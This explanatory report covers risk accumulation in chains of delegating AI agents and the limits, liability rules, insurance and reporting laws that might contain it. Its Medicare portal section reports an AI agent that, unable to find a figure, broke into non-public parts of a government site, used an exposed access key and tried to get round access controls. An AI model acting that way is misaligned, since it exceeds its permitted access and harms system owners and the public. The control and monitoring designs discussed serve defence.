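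Accepting a rough answer helps only if it is very rough. *Improved Hardness Results for the Clearing Problem in Financial Networks* (Dohn, Hansen and Klinkby, 2024) shows that the problem stays hard even when a bank's payment rate is allowed to differ by about 10 percentage points from what its income implies. *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps* (Čertík, 2026) uses somewhat looser definitions of an acceptable answer. It proves the problem hard when the allowed error is up to about 25 points and gives a fast method when it is above about 28. A stress test with that much error could confuse a bank that pays 95% of its debts with one that pays 70%.

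These results depend on unproved assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted an assumption of this kind, the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm applies to logic problems of this type but not to NP problems in general, and that its running time is far from polynomial.

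The banking results still stand because they don't rely on the refuted hypothesis. They assume that P differs from NP, or that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and Čertík still made the PPAD assumption days after the refutation. OpenAI released 722 other mathematical manuscripts on 6 October, but none made progress on P versus NP, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The problem was still open in November, after the refutation, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). However, the banking results describe the worst case, and many real networks may be easier to analyze.

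Agents may come to operate under rules that resemble swaps. Tomašev and colleagues suggest agreements that name a backup agent and transfer the task and the payment to it if the first agent misses a deadline. One agent's obligations would then depend on whether another fails. The proofs about banks do not automatically apply to agents, but the outcome might be hard to calculate even with a complete list of such agreements.

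### What it costs to watch

Greptime notes that a call to a language model produces far more log data than an ordinary web request, much of it long, unstructured text. That text can include personal data, passwords and customer records. The tutorial *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* reports that the standard leaves inputs and outputs out of the trace by default, and recommends storing them separately. This protects people, but it also hides any loss of detail as agents pass instructions along. The trace would show that one agent handed a task to another, but not that a required security approval had become a formality on the way.

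Companies that won't show each other their logs could use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data. A supplier could prove that its agents had spent no more than $1,000 in total without naming anyone it paid. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such proofs add delay and computing costs. Agents that compete on price may skip them, and customers with less money may be unable to afford them.

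Human attention is even scarcer. If each of the 31 agents sends a person ten requests a day, and each request takes two minutes to read, reading them all takes more than ten hours. Tomašev and colleagues want routine steps to proceed without interruption and uncertain ones to require a justification. They also warn against putting a person nominally in charge of a chain they can't really control, mainly to take the blame. For the spending limit, one alert would be enough, sent when the grants descending from a single $1,000 permission total more than $1,000.

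## Which limits would stop risk from piling up?

If the grants made under one $1,000 permission add up to more than $1,000, an alert still lets the agents spend until somebody reads it. A limit makes the software refuse any grant that would push the total over $1,000. Researchers and companies have designed many such limits, but each helps with only some of the worked cases.

### Permissions that can only shrink

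Attenuation is the rule that a delegate receives only the authority its task needs, and never more than its delegator has. Insurers apply this rule when they let an insurance agent sign policies for them only within a stated class of business and up to a maximum sum.

*CAPMAS* (2026) gives an example with two hand-offs. An orchestrator holds a token, a digital pass that sets what its holder may do. The orchestrator restricts the token to the company's project data before giving work to a manager agent. The manager agent makes the token read-only and passes it to a database agent. The database agent can then read project records, but it can't change them, open anything else or remove either restriction.

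Somebody still has to check the token when an agent uses it. In the *AgentCap* (2026) design, every delegator signs its hand-off, and the software works back from the last agent to the original grant. At each step it confirms that the permissions did not widen and that nobody has revoked them. If any step fails these checks, the whole chain is invalid.

Existing login systems make it awkward to narrow permissions at each hand-off. *AIP* (2026) explains that under OAuth, the most widely used standard for giving software access to an account, only the server that issues a token can narrow its permissions. An agent therefore has to contact that server at every hand-off, which takes time. Some newer token formats, including Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) reports that no major identity provider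 natively supported either format as of March 2026. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also lists revoking such tokens as an area of ongoing research. A service that accepts a token without checking with the issuer may not learn that the issuer has cancelled it.

Attenuation alone would not have prevented any of the three worked cases. In the spending example, no agent gave another permission to spend more than its own $1,000. Agents with properly narrowed permissions can still use the same faulty exchange rate, and an agent with authority to approve bank details can approve them without checking them.

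### Budgets that divide

*Global Coherence* (2026) explains why careful agents can still overspend a shared budget. Suppose two agents share a budget of 10. Each sees that it has spent nothing, so each spends 6, and together they spend 12. Neither could have prevented this by checking its own spending more carefully, because neither could see the total.

The paper gives two remedies. A shared ledger can record all spending and block any purchase that would exceed the limit, or the owner can split the budget among the agents beforehand. In the spending example, either would make the 31 agents share $1,000 instead of each being able to spend $1,000.

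Quotas can stop useful purchases too. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests holding back 10–15% of the budget for unexpected costs and, when nobody knows which tasks will be hardest, dividing the rest equally. With 10% held back, each of the 31 agents would get about $29, so none could buy the $900 dataset even if the job needed one copy. Unused money returns to a common pool as agents finish, but 27 of them would have to finish without spending anything before another could afford the dataset. A ledger would let the first agent buy a copy and block the other 24 from doing so.

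If the owner knows the whole tree of agents in advance, software can check the budgets before any model runs. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes a single pass through the tree that confirms each agent's own costs, plus the budgets it gives to others, fit within what it received. Repeated attempts at a task draw on the same budget, so an agent can't get a larger one by failing. If agents choose their delegates as they work, the same check is needed at every hand-off.

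Even a budget divided among agents can be overspent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes what happens when a delegate stops responding. The delegator assumes the delegate has failed, takes back the money and can give it to another agent. If the first delegate was only slow, it may still complete its purchase, and the same money then pays for two things. The paper proposes setting the disputed money aside until the outcome is known. Lloyd's limit on gross losses is similarly cautious because it applies before any reinsurance payments are subtracted.

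### Limits on depth and repetition

A depth limit caps how many times agents can pass a task on. *AgentCap* sets a separate maximum for each kind of hand-off, so a research agent might be able to use search agents that cannot delegate further. If the spending example had allowed only one layer of sub-agents, the six agents could have spent at most $6,000 in total, even with the budget copied to each sub-agent.

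Limiting the depth of delegation doesn't limit how many sub-agents one agent can start. If an agent directly starts 100 others, and all 101 have $1,000 each, the possible total is $101,000 after a single layer of delegation. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend capping how many sub-agents can run at once. They also recommend giving each one a maximum lifespan, so that it shuts down even if the agent that started it is gone.

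The internet already uses a depth limit to stop loops. Every packet carries a counter, and each router subtracts one and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. A counter on a task would stop a loop the same way, even if nobody knew the loop existed, as long as every agent passed the counter on. A list of everyone who had handled the task would catch the loop sooner, the first time the task returned to an agent, but would also reveal suppliers that some companies want to keep secret.

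In the approvals example, a limit of three hand-offs would leave an item with three approvals instead of thirty. That would remove some false reassurance but add no checking. London's reinsurers eventually limited depth too, by excluding spiral business from their contracts.

Tomašev and colleagues worry about tasks that bounce between barely qualified agents. They suggest a cooling-off period before anyone can offer the task again, or a fee that rises when agents re-delegate often. If the fee starts at 10 cents and doubles each time, a $1,000 budget covers only 13 re-delegations. London's brokers also charged for every placement, but they kept the money, which encouraged them to arrange more placements. A fee meant to discourage re-delegation must not go to anyone who can cause it.

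### Keeping a share of the checking

In the approvals example, each agent had a 10% chance of checking an item, and 729 of 1,000 faulty items reached the fourth agent. If every delegator had to check half of what it passed on, the chance of an item going unchecked would fall from 50% to 25% to 12.5% over the three steps, and 125 faulty items would reach the fourth agent. This checking requirement is the equivalent of the 10% of their own cover that reinsurers commonly kept after Hurricane Hugo.

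A sound item would then receive an average of 1.5 checks instead of 0.3, so the agents would do about five times as much checking. The three agents could save some of this work by each checking a different third of the items, which would give every item exactly one check. But if one agent didn't do its share, its third would go unchecked, whereas random overlapping checks would still leave some protection.

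These figures assume that a check always finds the fault. Suppose instead that each check misses a fifth of faults. If the three agents make independent mistakes and check every item, about 8 of the 1,000 faulty items get through. If they share a model and all miss the same faults, 200 get through, however often they check. A minimum share of checking therefore reduces risk much more when there is also a rule about who or what does the checking.

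Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person who made the original request for new authority. A firebreak before any change to a supplier's bank details would give the company behind the agent a reason to check the details instead of counting approvals.

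A firebreak resembles a reinsurer that keeps the risk it accepts. It protects others only to the extent that the company can pay for losses. For example, many Lloyd's Names won their cases against agents whose insurance could not cover the damages.

### Caps on what agents share

Insurers limit how much cover they sell along one stretch of coast. An owner of agents could similarly cap how many of them depend on one tool, model or provider.

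In the exchange-rate example, all three agents fail together once in 100 runs. If one of them moves to an independent tool that fails equally often, all three fail together only once in 10,000 runs, when both tools fail. But the other two agents still fail together once in 100 runs and lose $200,000, so a company with $150,000 set aside would run short as often as before. If each agent used its own independent tool, the company would run short about once in 3,400 runs.

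The tools also have to be actually independent. Suppose two competing services take some of their rates from the same bank, and this source causes a tenth of each service's errors. The chance that both fail then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900.

The same caution applies to using different models. Reid and colleagues recommend it, but they point out that the AI Village already had agents from several companies when the false contact list spread among them. Tomašev and colleagues write that models from different developers may share weaknesses if the developers rely on the same few methods of safety training.

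### Circuit breakers

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for agents, similar to those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices move too far too fast. If monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour, or an agent's reputation score suddenly drops, the system would immediately cancel permissions along the whole delegation chain. A design like *AgentCap*'s would support this, since revoking one grant invalidates everything below it.

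Cancelling a permission doesn't necessarily stop the program that held it. Reid and colleagues therefore want every orchestrator to pass a shutdown order to its sub-agents. For agents that draw on a shared resource, they suggest slowing the agents down first and pausing the whole system only if that fails. They would also keep the trigger levels secret so agents can't learn to stay just below them.

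In the spending example, a breaker that paused purchases after three identical ones would limit the loss to $2,700 instead of $22,500, provided the agents bought one at a time. If all 25 bought the dataset in the same second, the breaker would act too late, but a shared budget would still limit the spending. A breaker would also act too late to stop the first faulty exchange rate, although it could prevent the next one. In the approvals example, the approvals look normal, so someone would have to find some faulty records before a breaker could act.

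False alarms can also do harm. The breaker might interrupt the booking of a business trip after the hotel is reserved but before the flight is. If an owner sets the trigger high enough to make this rare, the breaker may also miss real problems. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the level is difficult.

### Testing what one failure would cost

The owner of a group of agents can cause a disaster in a test system rather than rely on estimates, as Lloyd's disaster scenarios do. Reid and colleagues recommend making tools return contradictory results, corrupting messages between agents and taking sub-agents offline, then measuring whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

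For the exchange-rate tool, a tester would supply a wrong rate and add up the losses of every agent that used it. The total would be $300,000, although testing any one agent would show only $100,000. For the spending example, the tester could give the agents play money and tell them to buy any data they need. For the approvals, the tester could plant 100 faulty bank details at the start of the chain and would expect about 73 to be approved.

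A test becomes a limit only when the owner decides what result is acceptable. For example, if the owner decides that no single failure may cost more than $150,000, the three agents cannot all rely on the same exchange-rate tool, however reliable it is.

The results can also be hard to trust. Agents don't behave the same way each time, so the tester has to repeat every scenario, and the number of situations to cover grows rapidly with the number of agents. Reid and colleagues advise starting with a few agents in an isolated system and adding more only as confidence grows. A new model or tool could make earlier results obsolete.

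### An algebra of restrictions

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, combine several of these limits into one set of rules. The researchers work for subsidiaries of the Volkswagen group. When agent *i* delegates to agent *j*, the new task gets

tools = Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ

memory = Mᵢ ∩ Mⱼ

budget ≤ min(Bᵢ, Bⱼ)

Here T stands for the tools each agent may use, M for the stored information it may read, and B for its budget. The symbol ∩ means only what both agents have. If either agent needs a person's approval for an action, the new task needs it too. Tripathi and colleagues prove that combining two sets of restrictions this way never weakens either set and adds no restrictions beyond what they require.

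These rules would have stopped the expenses agent described earlier, which could read invoices but not pay them. When it asks the payment agent to pay one, the task gets only the tools that both agents have, so the payment fails. The same request would succeed from a manager's agent that has authority to pay.

The budget rule alone would not stop the $31,000, since no single hand-off breaks it. Tripathi and colleagues therefore add another rule that the amount an agent keeps, plus everything it reserves for its delegates, must not exceed what it has left. The software must reserve the money when each hand-off happens, or two delegates could claim the same dollars.

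In tests on records of 612 tasks containing 1,936 actions, the system blocked or held up 94.8% of the 842 actions that broke a rule, compared with 67.1% for an ordinary system that relies on users' roles and lists of permitted tools. It caught all 104 attempts to escape a strict security setting by delegating to an agent with a looser one, but missed 9 of 43 attempts to break out of a restricted computing environment. Most of its failures came from wrong or missing labels, such as a confidential document marked as harmless. The proofs do not cover these labeling errors. The researchers built the tests themselves, so results may differ for other companies' agents.

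The algebra limits spending but not the total harm from permitted actions. It gives each action a risk score and rejects the action if the score is too high, but it doesn't add the scores up. Suppose closing a customer's complaint carries a 5% chance of losing $200 of business, an expected loss of $10. If the ceiling is $50 per action, every closure is allowed. An agent that closes 400 complaints creates an expected loss of $4,000, while its budget barely changes because closing a complaint costs almost nothing.

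### Rating a chain by its weakest member

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes using an agent's test results to determine how much it may do. The tests cover whether the agent follows constraints, resists false information and changes its behaviour when it has good reason to. The agent gets a level for each test, and its lowest level becomes its overall rating, so excellent results on one test can't make up for failure on another.

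A chain gets the rating of its lowest-rated member. If agents at levels 4, 3 and 1 work on a task in sequence, they may accept only tasks suitable for level 1. A highly rated agent therefore can't win difficult work and pass it to an unqualified one. An agent's rating also declines over time unless the agent passes new tests.

Rating a chain by its weakest member ignores the chain's length. Suppose every agent does its part correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result. A chain of three succeeds about 97% of the time and a chain of fifty about 61% of the time, yet both would get the same rating. The rating also would not show that several agents share a tool.

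Baxi caps the penalties an agent could owe on its current contracts, but the cap applies to each agent separately. If 31 agents each have a $1,000 cap, their combined exposure can again reach $31,000.

Baxi also claims to prove that the system's "aggregate safety" never falls as more agents join. This measure is an average of the agents' test scores, weighted by exposure, so it doesn't measure the total amount at risk. Ten agents with $1,000 of exposure each and scores of 0.9 have the same aggregate safety as a thousand such agents, although the larger group could lose a hundred times as much. The average can also fall. If an agent with a score of 0.5 and only $100 of exposure joins the ten, the average drops slightly below 0.9. The proof wrongly assumes that any positive contribution from a new agent keeps the average from falling.

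Both proposals would come closer to bounding total risk if the owner set an allowance for possible losses across the whole job and each action used up part of it. Under a $50,000 allowance, an agent paying invoices of $9,900 would have to stop after five, even if each payment was below the amount that requires approval. Somebody would have to estimate the possible loss from every kind of action, much as an underwriter estimates a probable maximum loss. Adding these estimates would often overstate the total risk, since the losses may not all happen together, but it would not require knowing which agents share a tool.

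### What exists and what it costs

| Limit | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attenuation | Basic forms in use, such as read-only sub-agents; tokens that holders can narrow themselves remain uncommon |
| Divided budgets | Proofs and research designs |
| Limits on depth and number of agents | In use in programming tools |
| Loop detection | Partly in use, through limits on repeated messages |
| Retained checking | Reviewers and automated tests in use, but without a standard minimum share |
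| Concentration caps | Advice to use different models |
| Circuit breakers | Rate limits in use; chain-wide cancellation mainly a proposal |
| Rising fees and liability firebreaks | Proposals |
| Scenario tests | Used in research and recommended to companies |
| Policy algebra | Tested by its designers |
| Weakest-member rule | Proposal without a practical test |

Companies already use mostly the limits that are easiest to program. A program can count layers of delegation or messages without judging how much harm an action could do. These limits can also protect the company from a large computing bill, so a company may have them without having worked out the total risk.

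The policy algebra's test gives some idea of the drawbacks of stricter rules. Agents completed 86.9% of their tasks, down from 90.7% under the ordinary system. The software wrongly held up 46 safe actions instead of 23, and the typical permission check took 71 milliseconds instead of 38. The extra delay would add only 33 seconds to a job with 1,000 checks in sequence, while waiting for a person to approve something could easily add hours.

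Narrowing permissions so that a delegate can never have a tool its delegator lacks forces an orchestrator to hold every permission that any of its specialists might need. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator then gets all of them. Caps on shared tools require the company to pay for and maintain alternatives, some of which may be worse. Baxi's system would exclude most creative work and strategic advice, because agents could earn money only from tasks whose results a machine can verify.

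For many small tasks, these costs are higher than the likely loss. Suppose an agent schedules meetings and gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $5 to fix. The expected loss is 5 cents a meeting, so a 20-cent check isn't worth making. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip the full process, and giving agents standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. They would keep compulsory checks for things like payments and health data.

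Small tasks can still add up. An employee can reopen a wrongly closed complaint in seconds, so closing one is a good candidate for an exemption from review. But that exemption would also have let the agent close all 400. If the company had limited the exemption to 20 closures per request, the agent would have stopped with 380 complaints still open.

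## Who can act when a chain crosses company boundaries?

A company can limit its own agents to closing 20 complaints per request, but it can't build that limit into a supplier's agents. Its options for dealing with those agents depend on the rules the two companies share. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers on this basis.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow common rules that they negotiated or a platform set. In open environments, no authority covers everyone.

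Suppose the first of the 31 agents in the spending example belongs to an employer, and the five agents it delegates to belong to five different suppliers. Each supplier's agent starts five more of its own, and every agent again has a $1,000 limit. The employer knows about its own agent and the five suppliers' agents, which together could spend $6,000. Each supplier also knows about six agents, with the same combined limit. All 31 agents together could still spend $31,000, so each company knows about less than a fifth of the total.

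| Tier | Who could add up the possible spending | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The company that runs the agents | The same company |
| Federated governance | The platform or body behind the rules, if members have to report to it | Each member, for its own agents; the platform, if it can suspend members |
| Open environment | Nobody, unless every company volunteers its figures | Each company, for its own agents only |

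Under federated governance, the members have to agree on these powers before anything goes wrong. A marketplace that keeps no record of spending limits can't add them up, and one that must give 30 days' notice before suspending a member can't stop an agent the same day.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia had no agreement with OpenAI about agents. OpenAI was running an experimental internal model without its full set of safeguards. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that the agent's task was to find how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in different parts of the state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figure, so it got into the non-public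 part of the site and looked there.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's public address for security tips. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

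In all, 92 days passed: up to 54 before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it told the agency, and the last nine inside the government. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have saved about 26 days. To avoid the first 54, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents while they were running.

OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had meant to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. But the first notice, an email of 10 September, was inaccurate despite the wait. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, while the later statement that Gibson reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An early warning followed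 by corrections, as John Emney proposed for reinsurers in 1988, would have served the agency better.

OpenAI was also the only party that could have known how many organisations were involved, because each organisation could at best have found the activity on its own site. OpenAI's agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried and failed to get round access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They had also retrieved settings and logs through a public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales.

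The review found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's medical records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. The case involved only one company's agents. In a chain that spans several companies, each company might have to investigate separately before it knew whom to warn.

In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only to "consider" compulsory reporting with deadlines. The government's plans go further. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes a new regulator and standards that would oblige frontier AI companies to report such incidents rapidly or face financial penalties.

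It remains unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any Australian law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence that would apply to a company that develops a model and does not take reasonable steps to stop it doing harm. OpenAI had both developed the model and set the task in the Medicare case, but in a delegation chain, one company may have developed the model, another may run the agent, and a third may have sent the instruction.

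### Who pays when several companies contributed?

Courts are unlikely to let a company blame its AI agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave them wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

Dividing a loss among several companies is harder. Suppose a customer loses £1 million because of mistakes by agents belonging to three companies, A, B and C, and a court puts 50% of the blame on A, 30% on B and 20% on C. In England, the customer can normally recover the full amount from any one of them, and that company then has to claim the others' shares from them. If A is bankrupt, B and C have to cover its £500,000. If they split that in proportion to their blame, B pays £600,000 in total and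 C pays £400,000.

Australia instead uses proportionate liability for many claims involving only financial loss. There, B would pay £300,000 and C £200,000, and the customer would bear the £500,000 that A could not pay. So depending on the country, a bankrupt company's share falls on either its partners or the victim.

All this assumes that the court can work out the percentages. When three companies hold the records, or no single step was decisive, it may have to settle for rough estimates. A court eventually let Equitas prove its claims with a statistical model, but the reinsurance contracts behind that model at least stated who owed what.

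Contracts can decide some of these questions in advance, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse somebody else's loss. After the Piper Alpha fire, the platform's operator settled claims for contractors' employees killed or injured, then sought to recover the money from the contractors under indemnities in their contracts. The House of Lords ruled in the operator's favour in 2002, more than thirteen years after the fire.

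A contract can also require a supplier to report incidents quickly, hand over its logs or carry insurance. But it can't pass on criminal liability, and it can't bind people who haven't signed it, so an injured outsider can still sue whichever company the law holds responsible. In England, a business can't use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence.

It also cannot make a supplier pay more than the supplier has agreed to. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. Suppose B's own supplier charges £20,000 a year and has such a cap. If B has to pay £300,000 because of that supplier's mistake, B recovers £20,000 and bears the other £280,000. Companies in the middle of a chain may therefore bear the heaviest losses, because they have promised their customers more than their suppliers have promised them.

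Removing the caps could create a different problem. If A promises to reimburse B, B promises to reimburse C, and C promises to reimburse A, all without limit, a claim could go round all three, as claims did in London. Uncapped indemnities would make owners guarantee one another's losses, the one condition for a true financial spiral that current agent products lack. It would be safer for each company to bear a share of any loss itself, for example the first £50,000, and reimburse the rest only up to a limit it can afford.

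### Insurers with one model behind many clients

An insurer sees the risks of many companies at once, so it is better placed than most to notice when they all depend on one model, and it has more to lose if it misses that dependence.

Suppose an insurer has 5,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $200,000 through an AI error, and charges each of them $3,000 a year. It collects $15 million a year and expects to pay out $10 million. If the errors are independent, claims will exceed premiums in fewer than one year in a thousand. If one shared model causes all the errors at once, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. It would then have about an 82% chance of getting through its first twenty years without a claim, which could easily persuade it that it charges more than enough.

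Spreading the clients evenly over two models would help less than it seems to. Even if the models never shared an error, one or the other would fail about once in 50 years and cost the insurer $500 million, or 33 years of premiums. And the models may well share errors. Researchers from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that AI losses can be correlated even when clients use different providers (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*). The broker Aon has raised a related concern about failures at major technology providers on which many businesses rely (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

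Reinsurance may not settle the matter either, because the payout depends on how many events occurred, a question that held up the Kuwait claims for years. Suppose the insurer keeps the first $1 million of each event and buys reinsurance for the rest. If a faulty update to the shared model counts as one event, the insurer can claim up to $999 million, provided it bought that much cover. If each client's loss is a separate event, every $200,000 loss is below the $1 million threshold and the insurer bears the whole $1 billion.

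Many insurance policies don't mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover AI-related losses at all. Insurers call this silent cover, and they saw it earlier with cyberattacks, which ordinary policies sometimes covered unintentionally. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* describes AI exposure as building up silently in liability insurance, and doubts that the remedies used for cyber will work again. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard, where silent wording could lead to disputes over several kinds of policy.

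Insurers have mostly responded with exclusions. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, issued a set of them for generative AI in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that includes any trained system able to create text or code, which covers practically any agent built on a language model. Insurers don't have to use the forms, but a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) had seen a growing number ask state regulators for permission to use them. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from discussing exclusions to adopting them.

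The main exclusion removes cover under general liability policies for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. A wrong payment or a faulty exchange rate usually causes only financial loss, which these policies seldom cover anyway. A client would claim for that loss under cyber or professional liability insurance.

An exclusion protects the insurer by leaving the loss with the client, but it does not reduce the loss. London's reinsurers likewise had to keep their losses once nobody would sell them more cover. A client that knows it is not covered may be more careful, but its insurer has less reason to ask which models it uses and may stop collecting the figures that would show how many clients use the same model.

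Policies that cover AI explicitly have the opposite effect, because an underwriter has to examine the system to set a price. In 2025, for example, some Lloyd's underwriters began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays out if an AI tool performs worse than expected. However, the law firm Fenwick finds that explicit cover is less common than exclusions.

Whatever losses it covers, an insurer could limit how much coverage it sells to clients that depend on the same model, as it would for properties along one stretch of coast. It would need every client to list its models, its important suppliers and the most its agents could lose. But a client might not know which models its suppliers use, and the insurer would learn nothing about other insurers' clients.

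### What the law requires companies to report

Governments can demand information that insurers can't, but the main AI laws deal with one developer, one system or one incident at a time.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to recognising accumulation. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which it defines partly by whether harm can spread "at scale across the value chain". The Act treats having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU as one sign of a model's reach. But each developer assesses only its own model, and may know that 10,000 businesses use it without knowing whether a failure would cost each of them €100 or €10 million.

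The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to have written agreements with their suppliers about the information and technical access the providers need. These agreements could help trace a problem through a chain. But according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

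California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as one, because it injured nobody and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model failure cost each of 10,000 businesses $200,000, the total would be $2 billion, but lawyers could argue over whether that was one incident, just as reinsurers argued over the aircraft in Kuwait. From 2027 California must also publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which will combine information from several companies but cover only harm that has already happened.

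New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours from January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A travel company that runs thousands of agents on another company's model would not have to report under it. Unlike the other state laws, Illinois's will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But an auditor who examines one developer won't learn how much its customers could lose in total.

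A European law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, lets supervisors trace some dependencies across companies. Since January 2025, it has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including some of the suppliers' subcontractors. Supervisors compare the registers to see which suppliers the financial system depends on. In November 2025 they named the first 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The registers show who depends on whom but not how much they could lose, and they cover only the financial industry.

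### Would a central register help?

Regulators faced a similar gap in 2008. The insurer AIG had sold protection against defaults on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, and no central record showed who had sold how much to whom. The following year, G20 leaders agreed that firms should report privately traded derivatives to central databases. Standardised contracts would also have to pass through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller, collect deposits from both and take over the contract if either fails.

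A register for AI agents could work like the derivatives databases. Each company would report which models and outside tools its agents use and the most it could lose from the failure of each one. If 2,000 companies each reported a possible loss of £500,000 from the same model, the register would show a total of £1 billion. None of those companies would find its own £500,000 alarming, but if the model's developer had £50 million available for compensation, they could expect to recover only about 5% of their losses.

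The register would hold sensitive information, since companies don't like to reveal their suppliers and a list of the tools an economy depends on would be valuable to an attacker. Derivatives regulators reduce the first problem by keeping individual reports confidential and publishing only totals. The second is harder to solve because the register's purpose is to combine the information, which creates a new target for theft.

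False assurance seems the more serious danger. A company can report only the dependencies it knows about, and it may underestimate the losses they could cause. Different models can make the same mistakes, so a register organised by provider would make some risks look independent when they aren't. A quarterly report would also miss any delegate that an agent chose after the report was filed. Tidy figures made it easier for London's supervisors to mistake premium income for a measure of risk.

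The totals could also be too high. If three companies in a chain each report the same possible loss of £1 million, the register shows a gross loss of £3 million, although the net loss would be £1 million. European regulators had a similar problem with derivatives. Both sides report each trade, and in the early years the two reports often failed to match. An identifier shared along the chain would help, but only if every company passed it on.

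A clearing house is a less promising model. It can calculate what deposit to demand because derivatives have standard terms and a market price, but nobody can put a daily price on the harm an agent might do with access to a customer database. A clearing house also concentrates risk, so a mistake in its calculations could hurt every member at once.

For spending, companies can get much of the benefit without a new institution. If all 31 agents had to pay with one card with a $1,000 limit, the card issuer would refuse any purchase that took the total over the limit, whichever company's agent made it. Suppliers could still spend their own money and bill the employer later, so the employer would also need a contract capping its total payments at $1,000.

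For shared models, insurance supervisors could start with a scenario rather than a register, asking every insurer what it would pay if one named model gave wrong answers for a day. Lloyd's asks its syndicates a similar question about a Florida windstorm. To answer, insurers would first have to find out which of their clients use the model. The answers would cover only insured losses, and each new exclusion would reduce the share of total losses that is insured.
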